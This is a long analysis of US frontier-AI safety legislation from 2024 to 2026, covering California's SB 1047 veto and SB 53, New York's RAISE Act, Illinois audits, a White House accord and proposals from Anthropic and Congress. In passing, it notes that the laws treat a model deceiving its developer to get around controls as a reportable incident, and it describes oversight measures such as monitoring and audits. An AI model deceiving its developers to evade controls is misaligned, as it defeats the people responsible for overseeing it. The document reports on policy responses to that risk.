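The March version of SB 1047 covered any model that performed as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations, so it would have reached some of the smaller models that worried Newsom. Legislators removed that clause after the industry coalition objected to it. In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener complained that he would have welcomed the governor's criticisms in the months when he could still change the bill. If Newsom's office did stay silent then, he was probably less interested in repairing the bill than his veto message implied.

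Supporters of the bill blamed the veto on the tech industry's money. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action said it showed the influence of "the deep pocketed tech industry". Anonymous supporters told Astral Codex Ten that the investor Ron Conway had lobbied against the bill. Conway had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall election in 2021. The donation gave Newsom a reason to listen to Conway but doesn't show that he did, and supporters who had just lost had their own reasons to suspect a favour. The similarity between the veto message and the coalition's letters is better evidence of industry influence, though we would also expect it if Newsom had read both sides and found the industry more convincing.

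### The working group

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that a group of experts would help the state devise guardrails for AI. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment. Li had opposed SB 1047 in *Fortune*, arguing that its shutdown rule would destroy open-source AI, and Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her startup.

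The group did not simply repeat the industry's case, even though the governor had vetoed the bill and then asked one of its opponents for advice. The reviewers of its draft included Bengio, who had supported SB 1047, Markus Anderljung, who had worked out how licensing might function, and Arvind Narayanan, who had argued against it. The group published a draft in March 2025 and the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, on 17 June.

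The report recommends that the state make developers disclose more about their training data, safety practices, pre-release tests and effects on society. It also favours whistleblower protections, outside evaluations with evaluators protected from legal retaliation, and a system for reporting harmful incidents. It suggests that existing regulators might deal with many of the problems revealed by incident reports, so the state would not always need new powers over AI.

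Its evidence comes largely from history: the early internet, consumer products and the energy industry. The group used the internet to argue that early design choices are hard to reverse, and the other two cases to support combining industry's expertise with independent checks on its safety claims. These comparisons are reasonable, but they are far from the "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI that Newsom had found missing from SB 1047. The group answered that demand with a broader definition of evidence, arguing that good policy draws on predictions, simulations and experience in other fields as well as observed harm, because the science of evaluating AI is still immature. This was much closer to Wiener's position than to the position of opponents who wanted proof of harm first.

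The report also accepts thresholds based on computing power as imperfect but often necessary, as long as the state can revise them. Newsom had criticized SB 1047 for relying on such a threshold.

The report barely addresses liability, which had been the main means of enforcement in SB 1047. None of its eight principles mentions liability, and no chapter is devoted to it. This may be partly because the group declined to argue for or against any particular bill. But a legislator who followed the report closely would write a law about what companies must disclose, and would have little guidance on what should happen to a company that discloses a poor safety plan and follows it.

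Much of what the group recommended had been in SB 1047. The bill would have required published protocols, incident reports and outside audits, and it would have protected whistleblowers. Kohler and Klaus had even used the report's motto, "trust but verify", to describe SB 1047's approach in October 2024, when they urged legislators to preserve it. Ian Klaus later helped write the report.

### SB 53 from first version to signature

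In early 2025 Wiener started again with a much smaller bill. The first substantive version of SB 53 protected whistleblowers at AI companies and revived CalCompute, but did not require developers to publish anything. The Senate passed it 37 to 0.

On 8 July, three weeks after the final report and one week after the US Senate refused to block state AI laws, Wiener added the transparency rules. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes the amended bill as a "light-touch approach" meant to carry out the working group's recommendations. Large developers would have to publish a safety protocol and, with each new model, the results of their risk assessments. They would also have to report critical incidents to the attorney general within 15 days.

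The committee then strengthened the bill, as it had SB 1047 a year before. It added yearly independent audits from 2030, a 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents that posed an imminent threat, and a requirement that developers disclose whether they could shut down their models. It also exempted companies with less than $100 million in annual revenue. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill, and the state Chamber of Commerce asked for further changes.

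Over the next two months the legislature took the audits back out, raised the revenue threshold to $500 million and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. On 8 September, Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill, citing the lessons of SB 1047 and the working group's approach. Newsom signed it on 29 September.

| | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers of models that take over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million |
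| Safety plan | Publish and follow a plan that amounts to reasonable care | Publish and follow a plan, with no minimum standard of safety |
| Release | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published report on the model and its risks |
| Shutdown | The developer must be able to shut down all copies it controls | No requirement |
| Audits | Every year from 2026 | None, but developers must describe their use of outside evaluators |
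| Liability for harm | The attorney general can sue for damages | Nothing new, though ordinary negligence law still applies |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, to the attorney general | Within 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protects employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Protects employees who work on serious safety risks, and large developers need an anonymous channel |
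| State oversight | A nine-member Board of Frontier Models | No new regulator |
| Maximum fine | 10 per cent of the cost of training compute, then 30 per cent, if there is harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation |

### Why the second bill was weaker

Wiener and the sponsors made concessions to their critics in August 2024, but these do not explain the difference between SB 1047 and SB 53. The amended SB 1047 still had a duty of care, audits and large fines, and both houses passed it comfortably. Newsom's veto stopped it. An override would have taken 54 votes in the Assembly, five more than the bill had received, and Newsom would still be governor when the next bill reached him. He would almost certainly have vetoed the same text again.

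The veto therefore explains why the second bill had to be weaker, though not how much weaker. Some disappointed supporters instead wanted to join unions and critics of technology companies behind a broader, tougher bill. Dean Ball, who had opposed SB 1047, advised them to break it into smaller pieces, such as audits, whistleblower protection or transparency. Wiener did something close to this in 2025, starting with whistleblower protection and adding transparency later. There is no sign that he was following Ball's advice, but he was certainly asking for less than he wanted in order to get a bill past the governor, which is also a form of accommodation.

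The sponsors did not describe it that way in public. After the veto, Calvin promised to keep "advocating fiercely", and Encode Justice's Sunny Gandhi said the group would not let the veto stop it. Senator Scott Wiener called voluntary commitments unenforceable and said he looked forward to working with the governor's experts. In 2025 his office presented SB 53 as a bill that "codifies these voluntary commitments". The two statements can both be true, since turning a promise into law makes it enforceable. But SB 1047 would also have let a court decide whether the promised precautions were good enough, and SB 53 did not include that provision.

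Wiener left the duty of care out of the first version of SB 53, before the expert group had published even a draft of its report, so the report does not explain that omission. It later made the bill stronger, because it gave Wiener grounds to add transparency rules that the governor could hardly call unscientific. The report also does not explain the last round of cuts, in which the legislature removed the audits even though the group wanted outside evaluation. Those cuts suited both the companies and a governor who had already vetoed one bill, and either could have been the reason for them.

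Newsom's signing of SB 53 casts doubt on some of the reasons he gave for vetoing SB 1047. SB 53 has the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and its revenue rule limits most of its duties to fewer companies. It does not cover small models, and it applies regardless of whether a model is used in a high-risk setting. If these objections had been decisive in 2024, he should have raised them again in 2025. He may have changed his mind about thresholds after reading the report, which defends them. It seems more likely that he had objected all along to how much SB 1047 required of companies, and that SB 53 required little enough for him to sign.

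### How much did California lose?

People who see SB 53 as a defeat can cite Anthropic, which helped to shape it. Anthropic's July 2024 proposal combined published plans, penalties for dishonesty and liability after a catastrophe, and called the liability "the core of the proposal". SB 53 includes the plans, the penalties and the 15-day deadline that Anthropic wanted, but not the liability. A month after the proposal, Anthropic warned Newsom that with transparency alone, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face nothing worse than public disapproval, which is a fair description of the law he signed a year later.

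The fines under SB 53 are also small. The maximum of $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a developer just over the revenue threshold. Under SB 1047, a developer that had spent $1 billion on computing power for a model could have faced a fine of $100 million for a first violation.

SB 1047 never took effect, so it is fairer to compare SB 53 with what companies had promised voluntarily. Before SB 53, no California law required companies to have a safety policy, and they could rewrite or abandon one whenever they liked. Now a large developer breaks the law if it violates its own published plan or lies about following it, and it must publish changes to the plan. The law also protects employees who work on serious risks when they report them. Developers must tell the state about incidents they could previously have kept private, including cases in which a model deceives its developer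 to get around controls.

SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in some respects. Under SB 1047 as amended in August 2024, a company that refused to publish its safety protocol would have owed no fine unless it caused harm or an imminent threat, although the attorney general could have asked a court to make it comply. Under SB 53, a company can be fined up to $1 million for the same refusal, whether or not anyone has been hurt. SB 53 also requires companies to disclose more detail about the risks of each new model when they release it.

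Supporters of SB 1047 had often played down what it demanded. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz summarized most of its safeguards as having a policy, telling people what it is and following it. By that summary, SB 53 preserved most of the bill. The summary leaves out the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, which SB 53 does not replace. No other rule in SB 1047 could have kept a dangerous model off the market if its developer had published an honest plan and wanted to release it.

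## New York: the RAISE Act before and after signature

Three months before Governor Newsom signed SB 53, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Unlike SB 53, the bill as passed banned the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk. Its sponsors were Alex Bores, a Manhattan assemblyman and former computer engineer, and State Senator Andrew Gounardes. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, only after legislators had agreed to replace nearly all of its text. By then the super PAC Leading the Future had made Bores its main target, so the pressure was more personal than in California and is easier to date.

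### The bill that passed

The June text, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), applied to developers that had spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. They had to write a safety protocol, publish it with redactions and put "appropriate safeguards" in place. They could not deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. Deployment included a developer's own use of a model, except for training and testing.

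Each developer would judge its own models, as under SB 1047, but the attorney general could sue for fines or ask a court to stop a release. According to WRVO's *Gov. Kathy Hochul wants to soften New York’s AI bill* (2025), Bores defended the ban by pointing to tobacco companies, which were the first to know that cigarettes cause cancer and kept selling them.

The legislature had already removed three strict rules before the vote on 12 June. An earlier version of the bill on the New York State Senate's website required yearly outside audits, protected whistleblowers, and made developers not yet covered by the law write a safety plan before training a model large enough to bring them under it. Leading the Future launched in August, so it cannot have caused those cuts, though ordinary lobbying may have.

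Two days before the vote, the AI Alliance (2025), which speaks for open-source developers, told legislative leaders that the bill would undermine New York's role as a hub for AI innovation. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark worried that such a broad bill could hurt smaller companies, according to TechCrunch's *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters*. Gounardes replied that this "misses the mark" because he had designed the bill not to apply to them, a claim its $100 million threshold supports.

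### Ten days in December

In New York, a governor can sign a bill as it stands in return for a promise that the legislature will amend it in the next session. On 9 December, according to David Dayen of The American Prospect, Hochul sent legislators her proposed changes. She had replaced the entire bill with text very close to SB 53. A person who had seen the document told Issie Lapowsky, writing for Transformer, that the message was "Take it or leave it."

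Legislative leaders would not accept a straight copy of California's law, and Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) reported that a veto looked likely. The two sides then reached a deal, and Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025. She signed the promised amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The table compares the bill with the amended text on the New York State Senate's website.

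| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Law as amended in March 2026 | Origin of the final rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has most of the duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on training compute | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | SB 53 |
| Models that pose an unreasonable risk | Developers may not deploy them | No ban | SB 53 |
| Safety plan | Must describe reasonable protections against critical harm | Must describe "in detail" how the developer handles ten subjects | SB 53, with firmer wording from New York |
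| Unredacted safety plan | State officials can demand it | The developer keeps what it redacts for five years, and officials have no stated right to see it | SB 53 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | New York for the 72 hours, SB 53 for the 24 |
| What counts as an incident | Actual harm, or events such as theft of a model that show an increased risk | Mostly events that injure or kill, or a model that deceives its developer | SB 53 |
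| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | SB 53 for the first, New York for the second |
| Oversight | The attorney general and the homeland security division | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, with power to make rules | New York |

Hochul had first proposed a 15-day reporting deadline and a flat maximum fine of $1 million. Legislators won back the 72-hour deadline and the higher fine for repeat offences. They also gained the new office and tighter wording on safety plans, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). For a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, the largest possible fine still fell from 6 per cent of that revenue to 0.6 per cent.

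The law keeps the bill's 72-hour reporting deadline but defines an incident more narrowly, so the deadline is less of a victory than it looks. Under the bill, if thieves copied a frontier model, the developer would have had to report the theft within 72 hours if it showed an increased risk of critical harm, even before anyone was harmed. Under the law, the developer has to report the theft only if someone dies or is injured. Companies therefore have to report fewer of the near misses that could warn the state in advance.

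The revenue threshold also lets some powerful developers avoid most of the duties. A startup can spend hundreds of millions of investors' dollars on a model before it earns much revenue. It would still have to report incidents and publish basic facts about the model, but it would not have to publish a safety plan. The bill had also covered models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, if the distillation cost more than $5 million. The sponsors wanted that rule to cover companies such as China's DeepSeek. Hochul's draft dropped it, and one of Lapowsky's sources complained that the governor had "let China off the hook".

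The law requires more than the bill did in a few respects. Large developers must send the new office a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. They also pay for the office, and they may not operate in New York without filing a disclosure statement. The statement covers ownership, addresses and contacts, and the law gives the office no power to refuse it on safety grounds. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day. The office's power to make rules could matter more, because the office may consider requiring developers to send in their safety plans, which might restore some of the access the bill would have given officials.

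Gounardes told City & State that New York now had "the strongest law in the country". That was a fair claim about deadlines, repeat fines and oversight when Hochul signed the bill, but New York's law lacks California's protections for whistleblowers at AI companies.

### The pressure, by date

| Date | Pressure on state AI laws | The RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | | Both houses pass it |
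| 1 July | The US Senate votes 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill | |
| August | Investors and executives launch Leading the Future | |
| 29 September | | Newsom signs SB 53, and the New York sponsors compare their bill to it |
| November | News reports name Bores as a target of Leading the Future | |
| Early December | A second attempt at a moratorium fails to get into the annual defence bill | |
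| 9 December | Leading the Future's first ad against Bores appears the same week | Hochul proposes her rewrite |
| 11 December | President Trump signs an order against state AI laws | |
| 19 December | | Hochul signs the bill |

Congress had twice declined to stop the states. Trump's order directs federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order suggests several arguments, including that disclosure rules force companies to speak and that one state's rules in effect govern the whole country. It also threatens states with the loss of federal broadband money, but it does not itself cancel any state law.

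The order is a poor explanation for Hochul's rewrite. She proposed it two days before Trump signed the order, although he had already announced his plan and she acknowledged that it was part of her thinking. Copying SB 53 would not have protected New York much from the order, because California's law also requires companies to disclose information. Hochul signed the bill eight days after the order, and nothing suggests that she was trying to avoid a fight with Washington. She wrote, "The federal government doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI."

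The industry's campaign is a more plausible influence. The American Innovators Network, a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, spent over $300,000 against AI regulation in New York that year, Lapowsky reports. Alphabet and Meta focused their state lobbying on bills like the RAISE Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). Leading the Future campaigned for three months to change the bill and gave money to Hochul's 2026 re-election campaign, the San Francisco Public Press found. Leading the Future's ad against Bores claimed that the bill would "crush innovation" through a "chaotic patchwork of state rules".

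The congressional primary was then more than six months away, so Lapowsky suspected that the ad was also aimed at Hochul. Bores called the campaign "a message to the governor", as quoted by Fox News, and said its backers wanted her to fear becoming their next target. It is unclear from the dates whether the ad influenced her. Copying another state's law takes little time, so Hochul could have reacted to the ad within days, or she could have decided weeks earlier.

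### Pressure or one standard?

Hochul gave two reasons for her changes. One, in her signing memo, was that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). This objection is partly fair, because the bill did not define an "appropriate" safeguard or an "unreasonable" risk. But it does not explain the smaller fines, since a large fine can be as specific as a small one.

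Hochul also cited uniformity, saying in a statement that the law created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" (quoted in Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025). Julie Samuels, president of the industry group Tech:NYC, had argued that if New York copied California, there would be "a de facto national standard".

OpenAI and Anthropic, which were on opposite sides of the wider dispute, both welcomed the New York law's similarity to California's SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, by Andrews, reports that OpenAI's Chris Lehane still preferred a federal law but called the combination of the two states "a big step in the right direction". The New York bill's sponsors, Gounardes and Bores (2025), had made the comparison themselves on the day Newsom signed SB 53, writing in *California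 Shows Commonsense AI Safeguards are Possible* that their bill was "like California's new law" in doing "a simple, crucial thing". They wanted their bill to share SB 53's respectability, but the comparison also made it easier to ask why New York needed a different text.

The wish for one standard explains some of the changes much better than others. A company that operates in both New York and California saves work if the two states use the same definitions, thresholds and forms, but it gains nothing from equal fines unless it breaks the law. A developer could also have obeyed both New York's ban on unreasonable risk and California's law, and New York would then have set the stricter national standard. The wish for uniformity is not a reason to prefer either state's rules, and Hochul chose the weaker ones.

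During the negotiations, Tech:NYC indicated that it preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to SB 53's, according to Lapowsky's sources, but Hochul ignored this in her draft. That counts against the idea that she was just doing what lobbyists asked, since she would then have kept the language they liked. Copying all of SB 53's text makes more sense if she valued a match with California, or wanted a quick solution that another Democratic governor had already defended. But an exact match cannot have been essential to her, because she then accepted a different deadline, different fines and a new office when legislators insisted.

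There is little direct evidence that Hochul acted out of fear of the super PAC. One of Lapowsky's sources, who had read the draft, said, "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her," but this was a guess. Hochul's spokesperson said that campaign donations "have no impact on government decisions". Both sides also raised money for her. Tech:NYC and Ron Conway, the investor who reportedly lobbied against SB 1047, held fundraisers, and Bores held one that raised $250,000. Some of Dayen's sources thought she had delayed acting on the bill to collect as much as possible from everyone.

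In California, Newsom vetoed a ban on releasing unreasonably risky models in September 2024, almost a year before the super PAC Leading the Future existed. A Democratic governor of a state with a large technology industry could evidently reject such a ban without pressure from a super PAC. Hochul had championed public investment in computing power for AI, so she had her own reasons to sympathize with the industry. She probably wanted a lighter law anyway, and SB 53 gave her a politically acceptable model. Lobbying and the prospect of attack ads in an election year made the original bill politically harder to sign, but how much the super PAC added to that pressure is unknown.

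There is less doubt that the sponsors were accommodating an opponent. If Hochul had done nothing by the end of the year, the bill would have died. The sponsors gave up the ban, the large fines and officials' access to unredacted plans, and in return got a law somewhat stronger than California's. Shortly before the agreement, Gounardes had asked whether New York would "cave" to "Big Tech and VC bullies". Afterwards he called the result an "enormous win" in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). Bores said they had proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". Bores was about to ask voters to elect him on his record and had good reason to present the compromise as a victory.

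### What became of Bores

Bores was running in the Democratic primary for the Manhattan seat of Jerry Nadler, who was retiring from Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $7 million on ads against him, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday, and groups with links to Anthropic spent money in response. Public First, a network of super PACs that favours regulation, spent roughly $13 million to support him, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another assemblyman, on 23 June 2026.

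Bores was Leading the Future's main target, but his loss to Lasher is poor evidence that the group's money decided the race. By these figures, AI groups spent nearly twice as much for Bores as Leading the Future spent against him. Lasher had once worked for Nadler and was his chosen successor. He had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and his name came right after Bores's on the June bill, so voters did not choose an opponent of AI regulation. Fortune (2026) concluded that across 35 elections AI companies were "getting very little in return" for their money.

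The campaign could still succeed by discouraging other legislators, as Bores warned it would. A politician who sees a colleague face $7 million of hostile ads may decide to work on something else, without anyone knowing about the bill they would have written. The attacks also hurt Leading the Future by making Bores nationally known and bringing in the money that supported him. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) found no sign in the result that future candidates would abandon AI safety. Illinois enacted mandatory audits of large developers the month after the primary. *Give the American people a say in how AI develops* (Gioino, 2026) reports that by September Bores was urging Democrats to agree on a common AI policy and said that "even the questions that are being asked are up for grabs".

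## The return of audits, testing and powers to block a model

Two weeks after Alex Bores lost his primary in New York, Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed a law requiring yearly outside audits of large AI developers. Legislators had removed similar requirements from both SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Before the end of 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asking for the government to have the power to stop training runs, and two members of Congress had proposed banning superintelligence.

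These demands help to test why advocates had earlier asked for less. Advocates who accepted transparency laws for tactical reasons would ask for more once conditions improved, while those who had become convinced that transparency was enough would not. But advocates who thought transparency was right only until the dangers became clearer would also ask for more. The timing of the demands can help distinguish them from the tactical advocates, who would wait for friendlier politicians rather than better evidence.

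| Measure or proposal, 2026 | What is binding | Who enforces it | How close to licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Safety plans, incident reports and yearly audits | The state attorney general, with fines | Far, because a bad audit does not stop a release |
| White House testing framework | Nothing | Nobody | Far, because the order behind it rules out mandatory licensing |
| White House accord | Nothing | Nobody | Far, because companies oversee themselves |
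| Anthropic's June framework | Nothing unless Congress acts | The federal government, after outside tests | Close, because the government could block a release |
| Amodei's November plan | Nothing unless legislators act | A government agency | Very close, because the agency could also stop training |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Nothing unless Congress passes it | A new federal regulator and the criminal courts | Stricter, because it adds a permanent ban |

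### Audits in Illinois

The Illinois legislature passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 27 May by 110 votes to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, according to Airia's *Illinois SB 315 Is a Governance Framework* (2026). Most of it follows laws in California and New York. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. They must also send the agency regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

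Illinois SB 315 adds a new audit requirement: a developer with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must hire an independent third party to check its compliance annually. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move to independent verification from sole reliance on developers' own accounts. A developer that breaks its own safety plan also breaks the law in California, but the state may never learn of the violation. An auditor with access to the company could discover it. The summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* mentions rules on auditors' access and on publishing their results.

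The audits have limits, however. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the act closely follows the definitions and structure of the California and New York laws, so auditors will mostly check whether a company kept its promises, not whether the promises were adequate. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. The audits start in January 2028, a year after most of the law takes effect and two years later than California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required.

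Illinois therefore recovered one of the things that advocates had lost in California and New York, with almost no opposition in the legislature. It probably helped that those two larger states had already settled the definitions and thresholds, which gave Illinois a template. Companies may also have liked a clause that stops Illinois towns and cities from making their own AI rules.

### Voluntary tests and voluntary audits

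President Trump's order of June 2026 called for voluntary tests of frontier models. The White House finalized a framework for the tests in August but had not published it by 10 September, CBS News reported. Without the text, outsiders could not tell what participating companies had agreed to or whether the tests were any good.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, is at least public. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers:

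- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator who checks them too
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes what they find

The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. Greg Brockman, who had backed the super PAC Leading the Future a year earlier, signed for OpenAI. The accord says that turning these measures into law may eventually make sense, but it creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves.

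It also had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. Each company must set up its internal team and hire its outside auditor by 31 December, though *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) points out that missing the date carries no penalty. A roadmap of technical controls for cybersecurity and biosecurity is due the same day, according to the Chinese financial news report *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (CFi.CN, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives January dates for minimum control standards and reviews by company boards. The companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before they have to settle the standards the auditors will apply.

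The day before the signing, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objected that safety claims about AI still depend on tests by the developers themselves or by "company-selected vendors". It proposed a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, help to fund them through industry fees and assign them to companies. Auditors assigned this way would have less reason to please the developer. The accord lets companies choose their auditors, and the Illinois law has developers hire their own, though it requires the auditors to be independent.

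Voluntary promises had failed to satisfy advocates before. No authority could enforce the companies' earlier pledges on testing and risk thresholds, and none can enforce the accord. Its first promises are easier to check, though, because outsiders can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. Under the earlier pledges, they could hardly have known whether a risk had crossed a threshold the company had set for itself.

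The accord may also be a concession by opponents of regulation. Amodei had called for a slowdown about two weeks earlier, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced their ban 26 days earlier. The administration opposed new rules and companies feared them, so both had good reason to offer audits before a legislature imposed something harsher. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the president's leadership for companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei also signed, but told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Nobody involved has said publicly that the purpose was to prevent a law, so this explanation is inferred from the timing and the parties' interests.

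### Why Anthropic asked for more

Anthropic is the best case for testing the tactical explanation because its positions on SB 1047 and SB 53 are on record. On 10 June 2026, it asked Congress to require independent testing and to let the government block dangerous releases.

According to Quartz (2026), the rules would cover models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, a tenth of the figure in SB 1047. They would apply only to companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in spending on AI research and development. Testers would look at biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and AI that speeds up AI research. Amodei compared the scheme to the Federal Aviation Administration, which does not let an airliner carry passengers until it passes inspection.

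In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei gives two different reasons for having asked for less before. The first is tactical. He writes that measures such as transparency laws were not enough but "felt like all that was possible", because most policymakers saw AI as an ordinary consumer technology. He also writes that "the right approach at that time was transparency", because nobody in 2023 and 2024 knew what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have created useless paperwork and missed the real dangers.

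Anthropic's 2024 letters are better evidence than his later memory, and they partly support each reason. The company had wanted liability after a catastrophe, so it accepted less than it had thought necessary when it endorsed SB 53, which did not include that liability. But in 2024 it also argued against letting the state act before harm occurred, except in narrow cases, so its support for mandatory tests and blocking powers looks like a real change of mind.

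Amodei published his proposal at a time that seemed politically unfavorable. Eight days earlier, Trump had signed an order that ruled out mandatory licensing. The midterm elections were almost five months away, and Anthropic was on bad terms with the White House. New evidence of risk explains the timing better than politics does. Amodei himself cited Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April, which had shown that AI could threaten banks and infrastructure. He did think the politics were improving, though, and wrote that a "remarkable public backlash" against unregulated AI had made policymakers unusually open to action.

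Amodei's demands then grew again. In mid-September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) said that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that builds better AI, and a way to pace the whole frontier. He still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

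As the newsletter writer Parekh (2026) explains in *AI*, government agencies, or testers they license, would examine models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. The government could stop a training run inside a company as well as a public release. An agency would also hold back any model that reached a set level of capability without matching safeguards. Parekh calls the combination "something close to a license to train", which is fair. Under a licence, a developer waits for approval, while under this plan it could apparently go ahead until the agency objected, but compulsory tests and on-site inspectors would make that difference small.

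The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. According to Parekh, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. That 14-day wait is less than a quarter as long as the minimum in the law the company wants. The reason may be that a company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors, which is an argument for a law that applies to everyone.

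Anthropic has another reason to want the government to have a legal power to block models. Earlier in 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to block two of the company's models. Amodei now wants a defined administrative process to prevent what he calls arbitrary and secretive decisions. LawAI, which analyses AI law, also considers it a serious problem when the government uses powers not designed for frontier AI without giving the company due process. Such a law would expand the government's formal authority but could make its decisions more predictable.

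OpenAI responded differently to much the same evidence. Hours after Amodei's November essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, with developers raising the limits only as safeguards prove effective. They also disclosed that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September. But according to Parekh, they proposed no government role and no enforcement. Altman did not repeat his 2023 request for a licensing agency, though the autumn of 2026 was a good time to do so, which suggests that Washington's hostility was not his only reason for dropping it.

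### The proposed ban

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September. It would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligent AI, and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. MeriTalk describes the regulator as a cabinet-level agency. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, according to the OECD's *US Lawmakers Propose Ban and Criminal Penalties for Superintelligent AI Development* (2026). The Center for AI Policy's 2024 licensing bill had similar penalties.

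The bill's definition of superintelligence is its weakest point. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the official summary by Sanders and Casar, says the definition covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Amodei wrote in June that AI already produced most of the code at major AI companies and had made similar gains in mathematics, biology and law. A strict court might find that models already on sale meet the definition. The summary's other test, whether a system could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, is closer to what most people fear, but nobody can run it safely.

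The review process for systems below the bill's threshold could amount to licensing if developers must pass it before starting work. The bill would also direct the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The bill is not law, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that it was unclear how much support it would get. The article described the bill as a sign that Sanders saw an audience for much more aggressive policy.

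The bill is poor evidence about earlier advocates' motives, because there is no sign that Sanders or Casar had ever settled for transparency. A movement's demands can grow because new people join, even if no existing member changes their mind.

### What changed first

| Date in 2026 | Possible cause | New rule or demand |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic announces Mythos | |
| 27 May | | Illinois legislature passes SB 315 |
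| 10 June | | Anthropic proposes mandatory tests and a power to block releases |
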